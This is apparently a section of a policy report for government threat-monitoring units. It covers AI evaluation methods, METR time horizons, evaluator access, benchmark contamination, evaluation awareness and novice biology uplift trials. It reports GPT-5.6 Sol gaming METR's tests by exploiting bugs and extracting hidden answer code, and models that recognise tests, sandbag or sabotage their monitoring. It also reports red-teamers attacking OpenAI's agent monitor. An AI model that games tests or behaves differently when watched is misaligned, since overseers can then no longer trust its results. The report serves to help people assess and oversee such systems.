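No evaluator outside government covers every model. By May 2026, METR had no time horizon, its main measure of ability, for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. It warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the strongest models. When a result is missing, it is usually because nobody had time to run the test.

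### What companies let them see

Some evaluators have no more access than any customer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023. Three of these, all of Chinese models, had no company involvement. METR worked with the developer on the other 12.

An evaluator with early access can test a model before launch, when a bad result could still delay the release. Some developers also supply a version with the safeguards off, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering).

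The deepest access is to a company's internal data and systems. backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review unpublished evidence about their control over AI agents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced in October that a METR team had "employee-like access", and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six had Anthropic equipment and workspace.

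Evaluators with this access can examine the company as well as its models. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new weaknesses, which no test of a public model could have revealed.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which a model is as likely to succeed as to fail. It measures difficulty rather than the model's working time, since a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

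METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires people with experience in software, machine learning or cyber security to do each task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or four hours. Where it has no reliable timing, METR may use an expert's estimate instead. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits this curve to the results:

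chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, *t*/*h* = 1 and the model's chance of success is one half for any *β*. The S-shaped curve is the same as CAISI's, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, roughly the values for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the model has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 30% chance of completing a 48-hour task. The longest task it can complete 80% of the time is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), or about 1.2 hours. A minister would therefore be badly mistaken to take "12-hour horizon" to mean that the model can reliably do a day and a half of work.

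The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

Time horizons have grown quickly. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, from November 2025, as about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

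Then GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. In June, METR caught it exploiting bugs in the tests or using forbidden strategies more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent program. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of its horizon depends almost entirely on what one does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
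|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. That conclusion may well have been right, but relying on the trend is awkward for a threat-monitoring unit, which wants to know when a model breaks it.

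### How fast the horizon doubles

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Recent growth is faster. By February 2026, METR's estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 was 122.6 days, with a confidence interval of 99.6 to 149.1 days, according to akimakimov in *AGI Progress Journal*. That is about eightfold growth a year, with a range of five- to thirteenfold.

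A unit can use the doubling time to convert errors in the time horizon into errors in a date. METR's estimates for recent models are often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, which is one doubling, or four months, so a warning based on them could be four months early or late. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 or 270 hours depending on how cheating is counted, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or about 18 months of progress on METR's trend.

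### Objections to the time horizon

METR has too few long tasks. The current version of its test has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or longer, up from 14 in the previous version, but none takes more than 30 hours (METR, 2026). Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, a Sky News story, reports that METR is finding it increasingly difficult to write tasks hard enough to test the best models. METR's main reply to this objection is that it publishes wide error bars, which it says reflect real uncertainty.

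The choice of tasks also has a large effect. In an analysis for METR (2026), Alexander Barry recalculated the horizons using only METR's private tasks. Most changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry suspects the result just shows how much a few tasks can matter.

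Some of the statistics give odd results at the top of the range. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though this was strictly better than its real performance. The model's failures on a few trivial tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently and extend further to the right, and removing them made it steeper. METR also found a mistake in its method that had distorted recent horizons by up to 20%, and corrected it in March 2026.

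Human completion times are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though he can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. He defends the measure by pointing out that most reasonable alternatives stay within the published intervals, but those intervals are very wide, which makes this easier.

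A constant error, such as every horizon being 30% too high, would matter less than it seems because it would leave the doubling time unchanged. But Barry's errors tend to be largest for the newest models, so they could make recent progress look somewhat faster than it was.

The objection that METR's tasks are too tidy is harder to answer with more data. The tasks are self-contained, have clear goals, and can mostly be scored by a computer, which is rarely true of real jobs. METR largely agrees. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and it reports that project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks CAISI used. METR replies that the horizon describes what a newcomer with no background on a project could do, and that it has found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, though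 at very different levels. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the graph online as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, a reading METR rejects.

For a threat-monitoring unit, the time horizon is probably a better guide to threats that depend on tidy tasks than to those that depend on messy ones. Finding an exploit is fairly tidy, because the exploit either works or doesn't. Running a secret operation for months is very messy, because it involves deceiving suppliers and covering up mistakes.

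Epoch AI notes that METR's horizon also accelerated by 40% in 2024 and treats the two results as consistent. *General capability*, a forum post, suggests that both accelerations could come from a shared flaw in how people build benchmarks. Developers choose what to improve partly by looking at benchmarks, so two indexes can rise together faster than general ability does.

### AI-accelerated research at Anthropic

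METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast Anthropic was producing better models and how much AI was helping, whereas time horizons describe finished models. This is relevant to loss of control because a company whose models do most of its research could improve them faster than its staff can check them.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for internal models and data on training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's fuller list of what they saw, which includes metrics on both main stages of training and forecasts for a future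 model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

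Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The data are insufficient to tell which is right.

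Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9, from an earlier figure of about 1.7 in the published documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models. He thinks that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise hadn't changed.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, the figure Tadepalli disputes. Both sides agree that progress sped up, so a unit that only wants to know how long it has to prepare can leave the cause aside for now. The cause matters for forecasting because Anthropic can't quadruple its compute spending every year indefinitely, whereas help from AI may grow as the models improve.

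*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the milder public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

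The disagreement over 0.03 mattered because a factor of two was significant under Anthropic's own safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A government that had read only the public report would have thought Anthropic was further from that threshold than the company privately thought it might be.

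Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it aimed to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so reading it might not have settled the matter.

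### OpenAI's pretraining losses

OpenAI took a different approach later that month and published the numbers themselves. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wants developers to compare such figures and base shared safety standards on them.

A language model predicts the next token by giving every possible token a probability. The loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51. OpenAI measured every model's loss on the same text from its own codebase and kept that text out of training.

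METR's Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses and used a computer to find the best meeting point, which was February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterward, the sevenfold acceleration mentioned earlier. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the probability that its best model gave to a typical next token rose by about 2% a year before the bend and about 17% a year after it. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

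The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks public facts explain most of the bend. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw argues that METR should have assumed by default that OpenAI was catching up. This is a good objection, because a line fitted to nine months of data can't distinguish a company that is catching up from one that has permanently sped up, although another six months of losses probably could.

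It is also unclear how much a lower loss matters. Kaplan, who responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, points out that loss leaves out whatever a model later gains from reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader measures of capability, including Epoch AI's index, show no matching break in trend. In a note of 5 December, METR offered the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output, so that a better predictor doesn't automatically get more out of a long attempt. For now, a unit could reasonably treat the bend as a reason to test OpenAI's next models promptly, but not as a measure of danger.

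### What a government reader can check

The three METR results differ greatly in how much an outsider can verify:

| Result | What an outsider can check | What an outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | The calculation, from METR's published data and code, and about 15% of the tasks | The private tasks, and tests of versions that only METR received |
| Anthropic's acceleration | Whether public models show a similar trend | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
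| OpenAI's losses | The fitted lines, and whether the bend matches known events | The test text, and OpenAI's measurements on it |

METR had the best access in the Anthropic assessment, but outsiders can check that assessment the least. Barry's corrections and gw's objection were possible because the numbers had been published, whereas nobody outside can check the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let some elected officials read the full report.

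### Money, secrecy and invitations

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could presumably survive without any one company's support. It accepts free access and tokens from developers. The access is probably the more serious conflict of interest, because a developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite METR next time. People also move between evaluators and developers. At least one contributor to the original time-horizon paper was working at Anthropic by the time it came out.

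Contracts can also restrict publication. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. They informally understood that the review was only for confidential material, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on unpublished information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR's Sato listed the material removed from the earlier GPT-5 report, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions.

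METR had better terms with Anthropic. The company could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the missing material.

METR's record is some reassurance that it hasn't become lenient. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR's staff access that August, and METR then criticised the August report too.

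OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, but Epoch AI disclosed this only after OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had scored about 25% on the benchmark. Earlier models had scored about 2%. In January 2025 it became widely known that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about the funding. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that the organisation should have negotiated harder for transparency.

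OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the problems, and there is no public evidence that it broke the promise. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI had tested a different version, with more computing power and on an earlier set of problems. The dispute was damaging mainly because outsiders could not rule out that OpenAI had trained on the problems. Epoch AI responded by keeping some problems hidden from OpenAI. A unit reading any benchmark result should ask whether there is a similar hidden set and who paid for the other problems.

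### Commissioning a test

A government that relies on published evaluations gets results on questions someone else chose. METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. Testing takes at least one to two weeks, and publication can come much later. A government unit that commissions the tests can ask for partial results as they arrive and for tests of the specific attack it is worried about.

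It can also pay for things that evaluators lack. Suppose a unit wanted 30 new tasks of about 40 hours each, with three successful human attempts timed for each task. That would take 3,600 hours of expert work, or $540,000 at a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour, plus the cost of failed attempts. The unit would roughly double METR's stock of long tasks for less than the price of many government consultancy contracts. It would have to work quickly, because at METR's doubling time, a model with a 12-hour horizon would reach 40 hours in about seven months.

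Government money would make an evaluator less dependent on developers, but it would then have to satisfy a minister. Officials could read a commissioned report in full, but independent scientists couldn't check it unless the government published it. The evaluator would also hold material that others want to steal. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key to public models. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

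A government contract also doesn't give an evaluator access to a model. If a British unit hired METR to retest GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards, OpenAI would still have to agree. The European Union has a stronger position because the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf and demand access from the developer. METR already provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, and it also works with AISI, which would need the developer's consent.

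## What a test result shows about danger

Suppose a threat-monitoring unit learns that a new model has scored 80% on a test of dangerous biology. Before its analysts issue a warning based on that score, they need to believe that the model has the ability, that it will behave in ordinary use as it did in the test, and that somebody could use the ability to do serious damage. Any of these beliefs can be wrong even when the score is accurate. Analysts also need to know what the test measured, which can be hard to find out. According to CAISI, many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured or whether the measurements were valid.

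### Scores that are too low or too high

A capable model can look weak if the tester does a poor job of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing budget. In CAISI's tests, the developer's prompt made a 5–10% difference to GLM-5.2's mathematics scores. The prompt only asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence in it, so the model presumably knew just as much mathematics without the prompt.

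Better tools can also raise a score. AISI spent two weeks improving the agent scaffold of a leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. AISI's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved one needed. At the same price per token, an attacker with the better scaffold could spend about $13 to match a result that cost a tester with the unimproved one $100.

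People keep improving scaffolds after a model comes out. AISI found that on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, the newest models with a basic scaffold had historically done worse than the best agents from the previous generation. An open-weight model that fails a test in June could therefore pass it in December without any change to its parameters. A unit should date its negative results and rerun the tests behind the important ones.

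By contrast, contamination, the leakage of test questions or answers into a model's training data, inflates the model's score. Suppose a model could solve half the tasks in a benchmark without memorised answers, but has memorised the answers to 30% of the tasks. If it solves half of the rest, it will score 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 50%, or 65%, instead of 50%.

GLM-5.2 did much worse on CAISI's private PortBench than Z.ai's claims about its coding had suggested, but CAISI's figures don't establish whether Z.ai had trained the model on the public tests. Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 by 12 percentage points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 19 on PortBench. Its lead was about the same on both tests, at roughly 2.2 to 1, when converted to odds, which allow for the difference in difficulty. The lead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 over GLM-5.2 did grow, from about 1.4 to 1 on the public test to 5 to 1 on the private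 one.

Contamination could explain that growth, but GPT-5.5 might instead be better at rewriting programs in another language, which PortBench tests, than at repairing them. CAISI describes its own benchmark as uncontaminated and does not accuse Z.ai of training on anyone else's. A tester could check for contamination by writing new repair tasks as difficult as the public ones and seeing whether GLM-5.2's score drops.

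Models can also cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. An agent might find the answer in a file the testers forgot to remove, or write a program that recognises the test cases instead of doing the task. Evaluators usually count cheating as failure, which makes sense if they want to know whether a model can do the task as intended.

A threat-monitoring unit should not be quick to dismiss a test result because the model cheated. A model that can break into a bank by a route the examiner didn't intend is still useful to a criminal, and one that finds holes in its test environment has shown an ability that matters for loss of control. The unit can mark the attempt as a failure and report the cheating separately.

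A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to full marks that their scores no longer show which is better. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so the next model can score at most 2.4 points higher, however much better it is.

When models score close to the maximum on a test, their ranking is mostly noise. In CAISI's tests on 58 problems based on a Stanford mathematics tournament, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, a difference of less than two problems. Yet Mythos Preview was far ahead on every cyber and software benchmark. A similarly saturated test of a dangerous ability can still show that a model has passed a certain level, but not how far past.

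### Telling a test from real use

An AI model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it, just as drivers slow down when they see a police car, so the result may reveal little about how the model normally behaves. This ability to recognise tests is called evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes two early signs of it. While looking up information in a test, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus remarked without prompting that somebody might be testing it. Researchers later found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of alignment, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, and could often identify their precise purpose.

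*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, with 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. If you picked one test and one real conversation at random, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. People would do so 92% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. The true rate was probably higher, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

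Those models are now more than a year old. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) reports that current frontier models can often recognise evaluations, and provides a way to keep measuring this ability. The benchmark combines transcripts of the tests that developers currently publish with transcripts of real use. It includes real use because a model that called everything a test would recognise every test without being able to tell tests from real use.

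The benchmark also measures how easily models can detect each test, which is probably more useful to a government. A unit could give less weight to the tests that models easily detect, and rewrite them. The software works with any test written for the Inspect framework, so AISI and CAISI could apply it to many of their existing tests.

There is some evidence that models can behave differently when they recognise a test, though recognising one isn't misbehaviour and a model might act the same way regardless. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with tests in Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. AISI found that models can deliberately underperform when told to, but by December 2025 researchers had not caught one doing so on its own during a test. That is only mildly reassuring, because AISI's detection methods became less accurate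 on a harder task, where deliberate failures are difficult to tell from genuine mistakes.

A reassuring result loses much of its value if the model may have recognised the test. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, meaning that it behaves well whenever it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves one time in five. A deceptive model that never recognises a test has about a 1% chance of passing 20 of them, so 20 passes should reduce the officials' estimate from 10% to about 0.1%. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, its chance of passing all 20 is 67%, and the same results reduce the estimate only to about 7%. Another 20 tests of the same kind might not help much, because a model that recognises some of them may recognise them all.

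A bad result is more reliable than a good one. If a model sabotages its monitoring during a test, it hardly matters whether it suspected the situation was artificial, since it might have the same suspicion in real use. Such suspicion is also less of a problem in tests of misuse, because the testers openly ask for dangerous help and see whether they get it. They would be misled mainly by a model that hid its ability.

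### Written answers and laboratory work

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test shows how hard it can be to infer a threat from a test score. The nonprofit and its partners developed the troubleshooting questions with 57 expert virologists. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialities. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* warned that public AI systems now risked turning amateurs into capable threat actors.

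The score is good evidence that o3 knew a lot about troubleshooting, but weaker evidence of what amateurs could do with its help. Experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the relevant details. An amateur would have to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, spot any mistakes in that answer, and then do the work by hand. ExecutiveGov reports that, according to a NIST draft, automated benchmarks work best for structured, stable tasks with checkable answers, and less well when people are part of what is being evaluated.

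Some newer tests are closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI is concerned that benchmarks that use images chosen for scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that scientists deal with every day. However, the new tasks still test a model on its own.

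Researchers need an uplift study to measure how much better people do a task with a model than without one. They randomly assign volunteers to two groups, one that can use the model and the internet and one that can use only the internet. Both groups get the same tasks and the same amount of time. Without random assignment, the more determined volunteers might all choose the model, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of determination. The simplest measure of uplift is the risk ratio, which is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it.

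People do much better with a model when the task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people without a scientific background on written questions, and 47 people with one on coding and agent tasks. Across eight benchmarks, novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without. The models often did even better alone, so the novices seem to have made them less accurate. AISI found a similar advantage for non-experts who used models to write virus protocols.

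### The 2025 laboratory trial

The advantage was much smaller in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, all the volunteers worked alone in the laboratory for four hours a day on five tasks that imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

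The trial took precautions that many AI tests don't. Active Site registered its main measure of success in advance, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The models ran without the companies' filters for dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies that might prefer a reassuring result, helped fund the trial. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

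Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). One more success in the first group would have made the rates almost equal. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12% and 27%. Both forecasts were far too high, which suggests that experts can overestimate how much AI will help a beginner. Because the tasks were harder than expected, the trial was also much less sensitive. At the internet group's success rate, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

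A larger trial would help, but it would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from *p* to *q*, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

people. For a rise from 5% to 10%, *n* is about 430, or 860 people in all. At eight weeks each, they would spend more than 130,000 hours in the laboratory.

Researchers can get more information from each person by recording partial progress. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with AI models was ahead at 21 of them. That count overstates the evidence, because someone who gives up at the second step also misses every later one. Using a statistical model that allowed for this, Hong and colleagues estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. Combining all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical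 task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems fair for beginners using mid-2025 models, but it would be a mistake to apply it to everyone else. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since a real attacker could have some training, better tools or a newer model.

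### Why the models didn't help more

One explanation for the poor result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show careful handling. If tacit knowledge is the obstacle, a model that writes better answers won't remove it, and governments have more time.

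The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice, which developers can fix. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for evidence of this in the volunteers' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They studied one task that began with a design decision people could make entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 volunteers who had models as getting the materials right, but only 12 of them completed the task, so most seemed to have failed at the lab work.

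Many of the 56 had ordered several materials, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 volunteers finished with a design that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, which is about twice the rate the original count implied. If all 60 people who ordered materials had started with a workable design and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12.

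That calculation probably exaggerates the effect of better advice, because the people who got the design right may also have been more careful in the laboratory. SecureBio, which did the reanalysis with the research organisation RAND, also helped write the Virology Capabilities Test and so has some interest in showing that a model's knowledge matters. But the notebooks are solid evidence that many volunteers failed before tacit knowledge could make a difference. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better, and they expect future trials to find more uplift.

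There is also reason to doubt that tacit knowledge was ever much of a barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so security should not depend on inexperience. The trial offers some support for this. Its designers expected beginners to find growing cells difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the volunteers managed it with only the internet, and 69% did with a model.

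The evidence on whether heavy use of a model helps is also mixed. AISI wrote in its trends report that novices in its internal laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted with the model more. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship for the task of growing cells. Because motivation isn't randomly assigned, AISI's result could mean that the most motivated people both asked more questions and worked harder.

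### Standards for measuring uplift

On 24 November 2026, CAISSI published a first public draft of guidance on such studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Common methods would help a threat-monitoring unit, which often has to compare a company's study with a government's. At present, the two may use different tasks, volunteers and even definitions of success.

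Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), researchers outside government, had already proposed a framework in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. It takes four kinds of validity from older experimental sciences and adds a principle of transparency. The Active Site trial illustrates all of them.

Statistical validity depends on having enough data to detect an effect, and the trial's main weakness was that it had too little. Internal validity means that the model, and nothing else, caused any difference between the groups. The trial was strong in this respect because it blocked AI tools for the internet group. Four people admitted to using them occasionally, but excluding them changed no conclusions.

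Construct validity is whether the tasks represent the danger. The volunteers worked in a laboratory that was already equipped, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. External validity is whether the result applies to other people and other models, which is doubtful for a trial of beginners using models from 2025. Active Site made the trial more transparent by registering its analysis plan before it learned which group each volunteer had been in.

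Companies also release new models while a trial is running. Active Site gave volunteers GPT-5 on day 28 of its trial and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the group "with a model" had different help in August than in June. The trial took eight weeks to run and the results took another six months to appear, by which time companies had replaced the models. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who work on these studies and describe some emerging solutions, including shared libraries of standard tasks and test systems that keep track of versions. A unit with a standard set of tasks ready could start a new trial soon after a major release.

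Even a perfect uplift study would not measure the total danger. The number of successful attacks depends on how many people try as well as on how often they succeed:

expected successes = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds

Suppose 100 people a year try a project with a 0.1% chance of success. On average, one succeeds every ten years. If a model multiplies the chance by 1.4, one succeeds about every seven years. If the model also makes the project look feasible enough that 400 more people a year try it, one succeeds about every 17 months. A trial that pays volunteers to turn up can't detect the increase in attempts, because the researchers have fixed the number of people who try.

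A test result is more direct evidence of danger when the threat is a cyber attack. A model that breaks into a test network carries out the attack itself, without relying on a beginner to follow its instructions, and an attacker can repeat it on thousands of targets. The main doubt is whether the test network resembles a defended one.

The gap between a test result and real danger is even wider for loss of control. The best models passed over 60% of AISI's simplified self-replication tasks in 2025, but a real attempt would have to complete a series of stages undetected. AISI found that models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled with the later ones. If an attempt had four independent stages, each with a 60% chance of success, it would succeed only 13% of the time. The chance would be higher if the model could retry failed stages, but lower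 if its failures attracted attention.

### Successes and failures are not equal evidence

A model that does something dangerous in a test even once has the ability to do it, even if it fails in later attempts. If a model fails every attempt, the testers have learned only that they didn't find the ability with the prompts, tools and budget they used. Evaluators therefore often treat a score as a lower bound on what a model can do.

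A model can also pass a test without having the ability being tested. It may have memorised the answer, cheated or guessed, or the marking software may have made a mistake. Suppose a unit thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. The table shows how the unit should revise that estimate after one test, using invented figures for three tests of different quality.

| Quality of the test | Chance of the ability after a success | Chance of the ability after a failure |
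|---|---|---|
| Good: finds a real ability 70% of the time, with 5% spurious successes | 93% | 24% |
| Poor elicitation: finds a real ability 30% of the time, with 5% spurious successes | 86% | 42% |
| Frequent cheating: finds a real ability 70% of the time, with 30% spurious successes | 70% | 30% |

Poor elicitation does little to weaken the evidence from a success, but it makes a failure almost worthless as evidence, because the failure moves the unit's estimate only from 50% to 42%. Cheating and contamination mostly weaken the evidence from successes. After an alarming success, a unit should therefore read the record of what the model did and try a fresh task that the model can't have seen. After a reassuring failure, it should ask how hard the testers tried and, if they didn't try very hard, pay for a better attempt before telling a minister that the model is safe.

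## Incident reports and company disclosures

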